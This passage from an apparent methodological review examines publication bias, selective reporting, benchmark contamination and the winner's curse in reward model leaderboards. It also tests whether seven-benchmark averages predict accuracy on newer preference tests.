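With a test set of 300 people, even classifiers trained on 20 people never scored above 69%. The very high accuracies came from small test sets. The errors were symmetrical, though, so small test sets also produced very low scores. Chance alone therefore can't explain why small studies report better results on average. Flint and colleagues suggest that the low scores are less likely to be published.

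Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, put these ideas into a model. With n participants, the reported accuracy is

A + αn^β + w, where w ~ N(ζ/√n, c²/n).

The first two terms are the true learning curve, which rises toward a limit A because α and β are negative. The mean of w is the inflation in accuracy from overfitting, for example when researchers adjust a classifier after seeing its test results. The constant ζ here is unrelated to the ζₖ above. Researchers then publish only accuracies above some threshold. The next table uses the values from one of the paper's simulations (A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45 and c = 0.5), with a threshold of 80% chosen here for illustration.

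| Average accuracy | 50 participants | 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| True | 72% | 77% |
| With overfitting | 78% | 79% |
| Published | 85% | 81% |

Overfitting hides almost all of the benefit of more data, and selective publication then reverses it.

Saidi and colleagues fitted the model to published results on brain disorders and compared the estimated limits with the results of later, larger studies. For Alzheimer's disease, the estimate was 88% (95% confidence interval 84% to 96%), and a study of 85,721 people reported 91%. For schizophrenia, it was 73% (70% to 81%), compared with 80% in a study of 1,100 people. The method failed for autism, where the estimate was 87% (80% to 93%) but a study of 1,026 people reported 75%. This may be because the model assumes a single learning curve for a whole field, although studies differ in patients and methods.

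More recent reviews are cautious about the cause. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* found a weak negative correlation (−0.22) between sample size and accuracy in 209 studies. The association remained after adjustment for data type and validation method, but the full model explained only 13% of the variation in accuracy, and the review does not treat sample size as the cause. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) reports an Egger coefficient of 4.38 for 451 C-statistics. It describes this as consistent with selective publication, but also lists differences in task difficulty and the standard-error artifact as possible explanations. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026) found no simple relation between dataset size and performance in clinical prediction, and notes that some small datasets may contain easier tasks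 or richer data.

Diagnostic tests are a closer parallel to reward models, because researchers usually evaluate an existing test instead of training a new one. *Small-study effects and time trends in diagnostic test accuracy meta-analyses* (van Enst, Naaktgeboren and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 859 studies from 46 meta-analyses and found no significant relation between sample size and overall accuracy. In medical imaging, the odds of detecting a disease were 13% higher for every 100 additional patients who had it, the reverse of the usual pattern. Van Enst and colleagues avoided adding 0.5 to the counts, the usual fix for perfect scores, because it lowers estimated accuracy most in small studies and could have created this pattern by itself.

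### Size and difficulty in reward model benchmarks

A reward model normally isn't trained on the benchmark used to test it, so the test-data row is the most relevant of the three in Flint and colleagues' experiment. But reward model benchmarks are much larger than many brain-scan studies, and sampling error explains little of the variation between these benchmarks. Even if researchers published only their lucky results, this would explain few of the differences.

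Small benchmarks may well be harder than large ones. Difficult items take more work to write and check, so a research group can produce fewer of them. JudgeBench, the smallest of the seven benchmarks, takes its pairs from difficult existing tests. PPE Preference could reach 16,000 pairs because chatbot users supplied the votes.

The domains of RewardBench 2 fit this expectation. Three have fewer than 200 prompts each, and the other three have at least 450 each. The means below use the domain scores that Liu and colleagues reported, which differ slightly from those of Malik and colleagues.

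| Reward model | Mean score, three small domains | Mean score, three large domains |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | 75% | 93% |
| Skywork-Qwen | 66% | 90% |
| INF-ORM | 66% | 87% |

All three models score lowest on precise instruction following, which has only 160 prompts. But this comparison covers only six domains from one benchmark, and the score for Ties isn't an ordinary accuracy.

Accuracy shows no clear relationship with dataset size across the seven benchmarks. The rank correlation between the number of items and accuracy is 0.07 for both Skywork-Llama and Skywork-Qwen and −0.14 for INF-ORM. With seven datasets, it would have to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant.

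Egger's test would still give a misleading impression. For Skywork-Llama, b is 7.6, which suggests that small benchmarks produce higher scores, although the p-value is 0.37. Replacing the standard error with 1/√n and weighting all benchmarks equally gives a b of −4.8, which suggests the opposite, with a p-value of 0.82. The sign changes mainly because of RewardBench. It has 60% more items than RewardBench 2, but Skywork-Llama's 96.4% accuracy gives it a larger standard error, so a funnel plot would place it among the small studies. The second regression is also so imprecise that, within its 95% confidence interval, a benchmark the size of JudgeBench could have log-odds anywhere from 2.7 below to 2.3 above those of one the size of RMB.

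Liu and colleagues ran their reward models on all seven benchmarks and reported every score, so even a strong relation between dataset size and accuracy wouldn't be evidence that poor results had gone unpublished. Their choice of benchmarks could introduce bias, but a funnel plot of the seven can't separate that bias from differences in difficulty or labeling.

Sterne and colleagues recommend comparing the common-effect and random-effects means when a funnel plot is asymmetrical. For Skywork-Llama, these are 83% and 87%. In a medical review, a more favorable random-effects mean would lead reviewers to ask whether the small studies were biased. Here, leaving out RewardBench cuts the gap from about 4 points to 2. Much of the rest comes from PPE Preference, whose user votes get 42% of the weight in the common-effect mean.

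## How the choice of benchmarks biases the results

The seven benchmarks aren't a neutral sample of preference datasets. People decide which benchmarks to build and treat as standard, which results to report, which benchmarks to train towards, and which model to single out afterwards. Each decision can shift the mean, the between-dataset variance (τ²), or both.

| Stage | Likely effect on the mean | Likely effect on τ² |
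|---|---|---|
| Building benchmarks | Up if builders drop unclear pairs, down if they choose hard prompts | Up if one table includes both kinds |
| Becoming standard | Up if a benchmark stays in use after scores near 100% | Up |
| Reporting results | Up | Usually down |
| Training towards benchmarks | Up | Up if it affects only some of them |
| Singling out the top model | Up | Little change |

### What gets built and what becomes standard

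A preference pair needs a label, so benchmark builders favor pairs with a clear winner. Liu and colleagues examined pairs in several test sets and found strong preference signals, though they give no figures. Ordinary preference data are less clear. In Liu and colleagues' training collection, language models rated about 26% of the pairs as moderately or highly controversial.

Leaving contested pairs out of a benchmark raises measured accuracy. Suppose a reward model is right on 86% of clear pairs and 60% of contested ones. If 26% of a developer's pairs are contested, the model's accuracy on all of the developer's pairs will be about 79%, and a benchmark made only of clear pairs will overstate that by 7 points. New benchmarks that are made hard on purpose lower the mean accuracy.

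Researchers then adopt some benchmarks and ignore others. RewardBench became the standard test, and its leaderboard listed 166 reward models when Liu and colleagues wrote their paper. They kept RewardBench in their table and added six newer benchmarks, looking for harder evaluation methods or a stronger correlation with downstream performance. Combining the saturated RewardBench with benchmarks chosen partly for difficulty increases τ², as the calculations without RewardBench showed.

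The list of benchmarks could easily have been different. One figure in the same paper compares RewardBench with the average of seven newer benchmarks and cites M-RewardBench, the multilingual version of RewardBench, as one of their sources. The main results table has only six newer benchmarks and omits M-RewardBench.

### Missing scores in published tables

In the full results table by Liu and colleagues, the ten rows for specialized generative reward models have 70 cells for benchmark scores, of which 36 are blank. Eight rows have a score for RewardBench, six for RM-Bench, four for RMB, four for JudgeBench, and none for RewardBench 2.

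An average over the available cells would be too high, because the benchmark with the most scores is also the one on which reward models do best. The blank cells don't prove that anyone hid a bad result. Liu and colleagues explain that a dash marks an unreleased model, so outsiders couldn't run the missing tests. RewardBench 2 probably has ten blanks partly because it was very new.

RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B, for example, has scores on only three of the seven benchmarks (RewardBench, RMB and RM-Bench), and they average 81.7%. INF-ORM averages 73.8% on all seven, which makes it look 8 points worse. On the same three benchmarks, it averages 80.3%, and the gap is only 1.3 points. Liu and colleagues sensibly left the average blank for every model with missing scores.

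Evidence on how researchers choose datasets comes from another part of machine learning. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) examined 28 papers on feature selection, the task of choosing which input variables a model should use. For each new method, they calculated a win rate, the share of reported datasets on which it beat every rival in the paper.

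| Papers from | Average number of datasets | Average number of rival methods | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s and 2000s | 3.4 | 2.6 | 100% |
| 2010s | 6.9 | 2.9 | 75.7% |
| 2020s | 11.0 | 7.7 | 68.5% |

Some of these papers described more datasets than they reported results for, which is compatible with selective reporting. Only four of the 28 papers used nci9, a difficult cancer dataset with nine classes. Only one of those four reported accuracy on it, and in that paper an older method did slightly better than the new one (60% compared with 58.3%).

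The falling win rate has other explanations, though. Later papers compared each new method with more rivals, which made it harder to beat all of them on a dataset. The numbers of datasets, rival methods and new methods together explained 33% of the variation in win rates. Ebiele and colleagues also selected the 28 papers by hand.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena, the voting site behind PPE Preference, let some companies do this with language models. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. The researchers found no private versions from academic labs. (Several of them worked at Cohere, whose own models competed on the site.)

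They measured the advantage by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is unsurprising. But a company that published only the higher score would gain four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

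The advantage grows with the number of versions. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. The best score from two identical versions would then be about 6 points too high on average, and the best from 27 would be a little over 20 points too high.

### Reporting the best four of seven scores

Suppose the developers of each of the three reward models in this analysis had published only its four best scores. For Skywork-Llama, those are 96.4%, 92.8%, 86.4% and 84.1%. The standard deviations (SD) below are in log-odds.

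| Reward model | Mean, all seven | Mean, best four | SD, all seven | SD, best four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | 85.8% | 89.9% | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Skywork-Qwen | 79.3% | 83.9% | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| INF-ORM | 73.8% | 79.4% | 0.83 | 0.96 |

The means rise by 4 to 6 points. If only INF-ORM's developers selected their results, its mean of 79.4% would be just ahead of Skywork-Qwen's 79.3%, even though Skywork-Qwen does better on six of the seven benchmarks.

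Selecting the best results has a less predictable effect on the spread. If true log-odds follow a normal distribution, keeping the top four sevenths of a large collection raises the mean by 0.69τ and reduces τ by about 36%. τ doesn't shrink this way here because RewardBench is always among the four best and is far from the other three. In percentage points, Skywork-Llama's standard deviation does fall, from 6.8 to 5.7. If its developers had left out RewardBench and reported the four best of the newer benchmarks, the standard deviation in log-odds would have been only 0.43.

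Skywork-Llama's prediction interval widens from 51%–98% to 43%–99% with only the best four scores, because four datasets provide so little information about τ. Readers could at least see from this interval how uncertain the result is, which they couldn't from the 89.9% alone.

### Training on benchmark data

Reward models can do well on a benchmark because their training data include its prompts. The best-documented case is the dataset of about 82,000 preference pairs that Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled for Skywork's first reward models (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024). The maintainers of RewardBench told them that the dataset might overlap with the benchmark. A script that searched for shared sequences of at least seven words flagged 5,402 training prompts, which matched 673 prompts in RewardBench.

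Most of the overlap came from prompts that Llama 3.1 405B had generated. The RewardBench team suspected that this language model had been trained on the benchmark's prompts and was repeating them. The same script also flagged 15,349 prompts in Preference 700K, which many reward models besides Skywork's used.

The developers then removed the flagged pairs from the main source of the overlap and retrained both models. Scores rose from 92.5% to 93.1% for the smaller model and from 93.8% to 94.3% for the larger one, whereas we would expect them to fall if the overlap had helped. The developers suggest that the preferences in the removed pairs may have conflicted with RewardBench's labels. This is plausible because the overlap was in the prompts, and the pairs' preference labels came from another reward model.

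These gains are small enough to be chance, since the benchmark has 2,985 pairs and the paper reports one result for each version. Results on the six newer benchmarks are mixed. In the later table by Liu and colleagues, the smaller model's average on them fell by 1.3 points after cleaning, and the larger model's rose by 0.8. Nobody has shown that the overlap, though real, inflated Skywork's scores.

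Repeated tuning against the same benchmark may also bias the results. Liu and colleagues (2024) compared eight loss functions by their RewardBench scores, which ranged from 87.6% to 93.8%. Further data filtering raised the scores of unreleased versions to 95.5% and 96.8%. They wrote that they couldn't tell whether these scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

For the newer Skywork models, the Skywork team removed every training pair that shared a sequence of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched again, using shorter sequences and checking the responses too, and found no further contamination. But a search of the preference data can't detect benchmark items that were in the underlying language model's earlier training data.

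*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that this earlier stage can be badly contaminated. The researchers tested four base models (language models before post-training) on 20 general benchmarks. They gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in its input.

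ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. The researchers then recalculated each model's average with every leaked item marked wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

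ERNIE drops from first place to last. The adjustment is harsh, because a model might have answered some leaked items correctly without the leak. It can also be too lenient, because a model may have memorized an answer even if it doesn't reproduce the whole item.

The evidence that leakage is increasing comes mainly from agents. On nine of 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included rules found only in the hidden tests, compared with one task for the earlier Kimi K3. The difference is large, but a single pair of models is weak evidence of a trend.

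The paper didn't test reward models, but some of the leaked tests supply prompts for reward model benchmarks. For example, RM-Bench uses prompts from HumanEval, and PPE Correctness uses prompts from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. ERNIE reproduced 35% of the main GPQA set. A reward model built on such a base model could recognize the right answer without having learned to judge it. It would then do better on those benchmarks than on new questions, which would raise both its mean and its τ.

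Training on data similar to a benchmark can raise scores on it even if no test items leak. Singh and colleagues trained a language model on mixtures with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. Increasing the Arena share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had little benefit on other tasks.

### How many benchmarks it takes to change a ranking

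In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (May 2026) calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. They treated datasets as voters and models as candidates, so training on a dataset is like bribing a voter. They assumed that training improves the model's results on the chosen datasets and doesn't change its results on the others. They repeated the calculation for each model on two leaderboards and took the median.

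| Leaderboard | Datasets | Median needed, plain mean | Median needed, mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard, 4,507 models | 24 | 13 | 22 |
| MMLU, 22 models | 57 | 16 | 44.5 |

Mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over datasets. It is harder to manipulate because a very high score on one dataset counts no more than a narrow win. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. This difficulty offers little protection to a leaderboard with seven benchmarks, because a developer could check all 127 combinations.

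We can do a similar calculation for the eight older open reward models in Liu and colleagues' main table, where INF-ORM has the highest average score. If training on a benchmark could raise a model's score on it to 100%, four of the other seven models could take first place by training on one benchmark, and the remaining three by training on two. If the models were ranked by mean win rate instead, each of the seven would need to train on three to six benchmarks. A perfect score is an extreme assumption, but a plain average of seven benchmarks is easy to manipulate.

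### The winner's curse

The top model on a leaderboard usually got there partly by luck, so its score tends to overstate its true accuracy. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It arises even if every developer honestly reports all their results.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on SWE-bench Verified, which had results for 173 AI systems on 500 software tasks. Their method is a form of bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing data:

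1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the systems on them.
2. Take the winner's score on the draw and subtract the same system's score on all 500 tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because luck matters more in a smaller sample.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, but it is unreliable when several systems are nearly tied. In smaller draws, chance outweighs the tiny gaps between those systems, so the top scorer varies from draw to draw, as it would if their true accuracies were equal.

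The correction for first place was 0.90 points, which lowers the two tied leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. A sensitivity analysis with different ways of drawing the tasks gave corrections of 1.12 to 1.20 points. These corrections are large compared with the usual increase in the record score, which rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.90 points.

The researchers checked the method on 14 benchmarks by choosing the winner on half of the tasks and testing it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error for first place from 2.38 points to 0.73. It corrects only for luck in which tasks were sampled. Xu and colleagues note that contamination and selective reporting can also add bias.

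For reward models, luck in the choice of benchmarks probably matters more than luck in the choice of items. INF-ORM's mean is 4.0 points above the average of the eight older open models. We calculated earlier that a ranking based on seven benchmarks has a reliability of 0.79, so we expect about 79% of that lead to carry over to seven new benchmarks of the same kind. The remaining 0.8 points are the expected winner's curse. Most of it would remain even with unlimited response pairs, because it reflects how well INF-ORM happens to suit these seven benchmarks.

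Choosing a model for its high mean should have little effect on its estimated τ², because the mean and variance of a normal sample are independent. Choosing the model with the most consistent scores is riskier, because its low estimated τ would be partly luck and its prediction interval would be too narrow.

### Corrections and their assumptions

Selection models try to reconstruct the results that nobody reported. If f(y) is the distribution of all log-odds and w(y) is the probability that a developer reports a result of y, the reported results have the distribution

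f(y)w(y) / ∫ f(u)w(u) du.

The analyst assumes a form for both f and w, then estimates the mean and variance of f from the reported results. In medicine, w usually depends on whether a result is statistically significant. For reward models, the analyst needs a different rule, such as one that assumes developers report only their highest scores.

Skywork-Llama's scores can be used to test a correction for this bias. Suppose a reader knows that the developers ran seven benchmarks and reported the best four, so the other three scores must be below 84.1%. The average log-odds of the four reported scores correspond to an accuracy of 91%, compared with 87% for all seven. Fitting a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, with the three missing scores treated as unknown values below 84.1%, lowers the estimate to 85%, which overcorrects slightly. It also gives a τ of 0.90, compared with 0.67 when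 the same method uses all seven scores.

This example is unusually favorable because the reader knows the selection rule and the number of missing scores. Without that information, four high scores could come from an excellent model with no missing scores or a mediocre one with many low scores left out. In the infant-study forecasts described earlier, correcting for selective publication wasn't enough to make the intervals reliable.

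Bounds require fewer assumptions. The analyst fills in the missing scores with the lowest and highest plausible values and reports both averages. If Skywork-Llama's three missing scores could be anywhere from 50% to 84.1%, its mean is between 72.8% and 87.4%. That range includes the true 85.8%, but it is too wide to distinguish Skywork-Llama from INF-ORM. RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B has four missing scores, and if they could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, its mean is between 64% and 92%. 50% isn't a safe minimum, since J1-Llama-8B, another generative model in the table, scored 42.0% on JudgeBench.

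A better approach is to prevent the selection by having developers commit to a list of benchmarks before testing and report every score, including those of abandoned versions. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish the score of every submitted version and set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

The list of benchmarks can be short if researchers choose it without looking at results. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) selected datasets by measurable features, such as statistical summaries of the data. Their best method needed only five of 112 time-series datasets to produce a model ranking that correlated at 0.95 with the full ranking. The approach also beat random selection on language tasks, but it made little difference for recommender systems. Researchers would have to find out which of these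 cases reward models resemble before relying on a short list of preference datasets.

A fixed list creates a risk that developers will train towards the benchmarks on it. Keeping some test items private would reduce that risk, but it wouldn't remove the winner's curse, which needs a separate correction.

None of these methods can account for datasets that nobody has built. A selection model can weight each reported result by 1/w, where w is the probability that such a result is reported, so that it also stands for similar results that went unreported. For a kind of dataset that doesn't exist, w is zero and there is no result to weight. Bounds cover only scores known to be missing, and a fixed list can include only available benchmarks.

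Public preference data leave large gaps of this kind. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, and over 95% of the pairs are in English. Information seeking and coding make up 73% of the prompts, while role playing makes up less than 0.4%. If reward models behave differently on legal advice in Portuguese, we can't find that out by reweighting the existing scores.

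## Do leaderboard averages overstate robustness?

Researchers still rank reward models by plain averages. *Skill-RM* (2026) averages three of the seven benchmarks (RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench), which puts Skywork-Llama at 85.6% and Skywork-Qwen at 78.1%. Saying that such averages overstate robustness could mean that accuracy on new data will be lower than the average, that the average hides how much accuracy varies, or that the model with the higher average may not be the better one on new data. Benchmarks published since mid-2025 provide some evidence on all three claims.

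### Accuracy on later benchmarks

Malik and colleagues found that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Best-of-four scoring explains part of the drop. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, for example, falls from 93.1% to 71.8%, but Zhang and colleagues, who appear to have scored RewardBench 2 pairwise, report 79.7% for the same model. By that comparison, the format accounts for about 8 of the 21 points, and harder prompts and responses probably account for most of the rest.

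The 24 older scalar models in the full results table by Liu and colleagues average 89.6% on RewardBench and 64.1% on the other six benchmarks. This drop is mainly a reason not to rely on RewardBench alone. A seven-benchmark mean already includes the lower scores, so a fair test of whether it overstates robustness requires benchmarks outside the seven.

*RMGAP* and *Personalized RewardBench* test whether reward models can adapt to different preferences. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) used votes on creative and everyday requests from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) collected 1,800 pairs of creative writing in English and Chinese. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) converted existing datasets about safety and ethics into preference pairs.

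| Test | Reward model | Mean on the seven benchmarks | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RMGAP* | Skywork-Llama | 85.8% | 68.0% |
| *Personalized RewardBench*, three domains | Skywork-Llama | 85.8% | 66.6%, 67.0%, 71.9% |
| Subjective votes (Jia and colleagues) | Skywork-Llama | 85.8% | 68.7% |
| Creative writing (*Beyond Correctness*) | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 53.1% English, 52.0% Chinese |
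| ETHICS (Ghazaryan and Dönmez) | INF-ORM | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Gretel safety pairs (Ghazaryan and Dönmez) | INF-ORM | 73.8% | 88.3% |
| Moral Stories (Ghazaryan and Dönmez) | INF-ORM | 73.8% | 89.8% |

All of Skywork-Llama's new results fall below the confidence interval for its mean (78% to 93%) but inside its prediction interval (51% to 98%). The creative writing results follow the same pattern. The older Skywork model's scores on the seven benchmarks give a confidence interval of 57% to 84% and a prediction interval of 28% to 95%. Using the confidence interval as a forecast for a new dataset would have been wrong each time.

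An average can also understate accuracy on new data, depending on what the new test measures. INF-ORM did much better on the safety pairs and Moral Stories than its average would suggest, and both scores are slightly above the confidence interval for its mean (60% to 87%).

The prediction interval for Skywork-Llama succeeded partly because it is so wide. If we count *Personalized RewardBench* as one dataset, the model's three lowest scores out of ten were on the three new tests. If the ten scores were exchangeable, the chance of this would be 1 in 120. The exact figure means little because the three tests aren't a complete list of those published since 2025, but the new tests clearly look like they come from a different population than the original seven.

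### Harder tests and different preferences

New benchmarks are often deliberately difficult, so a lower score on one doesn't prove that a reward model is fragile. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge instruction following, reports that judges do worse on it than on the earlier benchmarks it compares. It also describes RewardBench 2, which was designed to be hard, as approaching saturation.

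Other benchmarks test whether a reward model can tell which response suits a particular prompt, an ability the original seven mostly don't measure. For each task, *RMGAP* has four responses that differ in features such as formality, length and technical detail. Language models wrote a separate prompt for each response, designed so that only that response would be suitable. For example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery calls for the formal, terse response, while a request to explain it to teenagers at a safety workshop calls for the casual one. Because the right response changes with the prompt, judging general quality is of limited help.

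*Personalized RewardBench* pairs a chosen response that meets criteria taken from a particular user's needs with a rejected response that deliberately ignores them. Human raters gave the rejected responses average scores of 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting the user's criteria. In the main results, the reward model isn't given the user's profile and must infer the user's needs from the prompt alone, so even a perfect judge of general quality might not get close to 100%. The best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, reached at most 75.9% in any domain.

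The votes used by Jia and colleagues have a similar problem. Two annotators checked 50 of the comparisons and considered both responses acceptable in over 92% of cases. The researchers also had GPT-4o suggest reasons for preferring each response, and the reasons for chosen and rejected responses did not clearly differ. Some users wanted more detail, while others wanted shorter responses.

Difficulty alone would lower every model's score, though, and the reward models with the highest averages lost the most on *RMGAP*.

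| Reward model | Mean on the seven benchmarks | *RMGAP* | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama | 85.8% | 68.0% | −17.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen | 79.3% | 70.0% | −9.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 64.7% | −5.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 69.9% | 67.3% | −2.6 |

Skywork-Llama's lead over URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B shrinks from 15.9 points to 0.7. Wrong labels could explain some of this drop, because an error rate of e multiplies every accuracy gap by (1 − 2e). But with 15% of labels wrong, a 15.9-point lead would still be about 11 points. The rest of the drop suggests that much of what Skywork-Llama learned is specific to the kind of preference the seven benchmarks test. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that a single reward model may not capture the diversity of human preferences.

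Scores also fall in a narrower range on the subjective votes, where seven reward models that score from 59% to 84% on RewardBench 2 score only from 60% to 69%. The averages therefore seem to exaggerate the leading models' advantage on subjective tasks, even if the drop in these models' absolute scores is weak evidence of fragility.

### Variation hidden by an average

A reward model with a high average score can still be weak in an area that matters to a particular user. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a Skywork reward model has the highest average across three benchmarks, at 90.3%, while the paper's own method, which judges responses against written criteria, averages 87.2%. But on the precise instruction following domain of RewardBench 2, the Skywork model scores 64.1% and the paper's method 81.9%. A developer who needs responses to obey strict formatting rules would choose badly by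 relying on the average.

An average can also hide low scores within one dataset. INF-ORM's 70.3% on ETHICS combines 97.7% on questions about virtue and 94.4% on duties with 42.1% on a subset about which situation is more pleasant. Sampling error is negligible because the whole dataset has almost 25,000 pairs. But Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that the lowest scores came largely from how they had posed the task. Their original prompt asked the same question every time and treated each situation as the response. When they asked for a pleasant situation instead, INF-ORM's accuracy on the standard version of that subset rose from 41.7% to 69.3%. On a set of matched everyday moral judgments, a clearer prompt raised it from 39.4% to 99.6%. Differences between scores can therefore reflect the test format as much as the reward model.

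Small samples can exaggerate variation too. *Beyond Correctness* reports that individual models range from 18.2% to 81.8% across genres and calls this severe instability. Both extremes come from Chinese poetry, where the percentages fit 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11 pairs, and the standard error for a sample that small is about 15 points. The results table also gives two reward models identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The overall scores for the older Skywork model, based on 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, are stronger evidence than the genre scores.

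Averages hide real variation across subsets, but the gap between the best and worst subset isn't a good measure of it, because that gap also reflects sampling error. Estimates of τ correct for this by subtracting the sampling variance.

### A reversal between two Skywork models

Skywork-Llama scores 2.7 to 10.2 points higher than Skywork-Qwen on all seven benchmarks, but 2.0 points lower on *RMGAP*. Whether this result contradicts the forecast depends on the scale.

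In percentage points, the seven leads are 2.7, 5.9, 6.7, 8.3, 5.2, 10.2 and 6.6. Their mean is 6.5 and their standard deviation is 2.36. Allowing for uncertainty in the mean increases the 2.36 to √(2.36² + 2.36²/7), or 2.52. Multiplying by 2.45 gives 6.2, so the 95% prediction interval is 0.3 to 12.7 points. The observed −2.0 is clearly below it. A rough allowance for sampling error on the new test lowers the lower limit only to about −0.1.

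The same steps in log-odds give a different answer.

| Scale | Mean lead | Standard deviation | 95% prediction interval | Lead on *RMGAP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 6.5 | 2.36 | 0.3 to 12.7 | −2.0 |
| Log-odds | 0.51 | 0.23 | −0.09 to 1.12 | −0.09 |

(The interval of about 0 to 1.0 in the earlier section on prediction intervals is a little narrower because it subtracts an estimate of sampling error.)

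In log-odds, the result is on the edge of the interval. The advantage of this scale is that the size of the lead can depend on the difficulty of the dataset. Where Skywork-Qwen scores 70%, the log-odds interval corresponds to a Skywork-Llama lead of between −1.9 and 17.7 points. Where Skywork-Qwen scores 93.7%, as on RewardBench, the range is −0.6 to 4.1 points. The interval in percentage points is the same for every dataset, so its upper end implies a score of over 106% for Skywork-Llama on RewardBench.

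But the log-odds interval extends below zero mainly because one very good result for Skywork-Llama widens it in both directions, as happened with RewardBench earlier. Skywork-Llama leads by 1.00 in log-odds on RM-Bench, which contributes 74% of the variance. Without RM-Bench, the interval is 0.17 to 0.70, and the result on *RMGAP* is far outside it.

The analyst should therefore choose the scale before seeing the new result. Log-odds are the better default for accuracies, especially near 100%, but switching to them after a forecast in percentage points had failed would be misleading. When the two scales disagree, as they do here, it's best to report both and call the result a borderline failure.

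The reversal is probably not due to chance. Skywork-Qwen leads by about 2 points in each of the four domains of *RMGAP* and by 2.5 points in best-of-four accuracy. With the illustrative clustering correction used earlier, the standard error of the overall difference is at most about 0.9 points. On the subjective votes, however, Skywork-Llama is ahead again by 1.8 points, though this is much smaller than its usual lead.

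*Personalized RewardBench* has a clearer failure. It includes six scalar models that Liu and colleagues also tested. With the three domains pooled, five of the six stay in the same order as on the seven benchmarks, but internlm2-7b-reward moves from fifth place to first. Skywork-Llama beats that model by at least 8.8 points on each of the seven benchmarks but trails it by 2.6 points on *Personalized RewardBench*. The prediction interval for Skywork-Llama's lead is about 2 to 39 points, or 0.3 to 2.2 in log-odds, so the result falls outside it on both scales. Six models form 15 pairs, though, so anyone who looks for the most surprising pair is likely to find a result outside its prediction interval.

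Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, report a much larger reordering. They generated five answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with ten reward models. For every pair of reward models, they selected the ten comparisons on which the two disagreed most and had Claude Sonnet 4 pick the better answer. Skywork-Llama came last, agreeing with Claude in 24.9% of its comparisons, while the older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first with 91.6%. Across the eight models that Liu and colleagues also tested, the rank correlation between this ranking and the seven-benchmark mean is −0.71.

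The 24.9% agreement rate is weak evidence about ordinary accuracy. Each contest uses only ten of up to 10,000 possible comparisons, and a single language model judges which reward model is right. The selection also depends on how the scores were rescaled, with each reward model's lowest score set to 0 and its highest to 1. One extreme score can shrink all the other gaps for that model. The model would then be tested mostly on comparisons where its opponent's score gap is large, and the opponent is more likely to be right about those. The method is useful for finding failures, but its agreement rates don't belong in the same analysis as benchmark accuracies.

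### Correlations between benchmarks

If benchmarks ranked reward models in unrelated ways, an average would predict little. Liu and colleagues compared the RewardBench scores of 31 open models with their averages on newer benchmarks. The relationship was positive overall but weak among models that already scored well on RewardBench. The following correlations use the 24 older scalar models in their full table.

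| Benchmark | Correlation with RewardBench |
|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.87 |
| PPE Correctness | 0.49 |
| JudgeBench | 0.42 |
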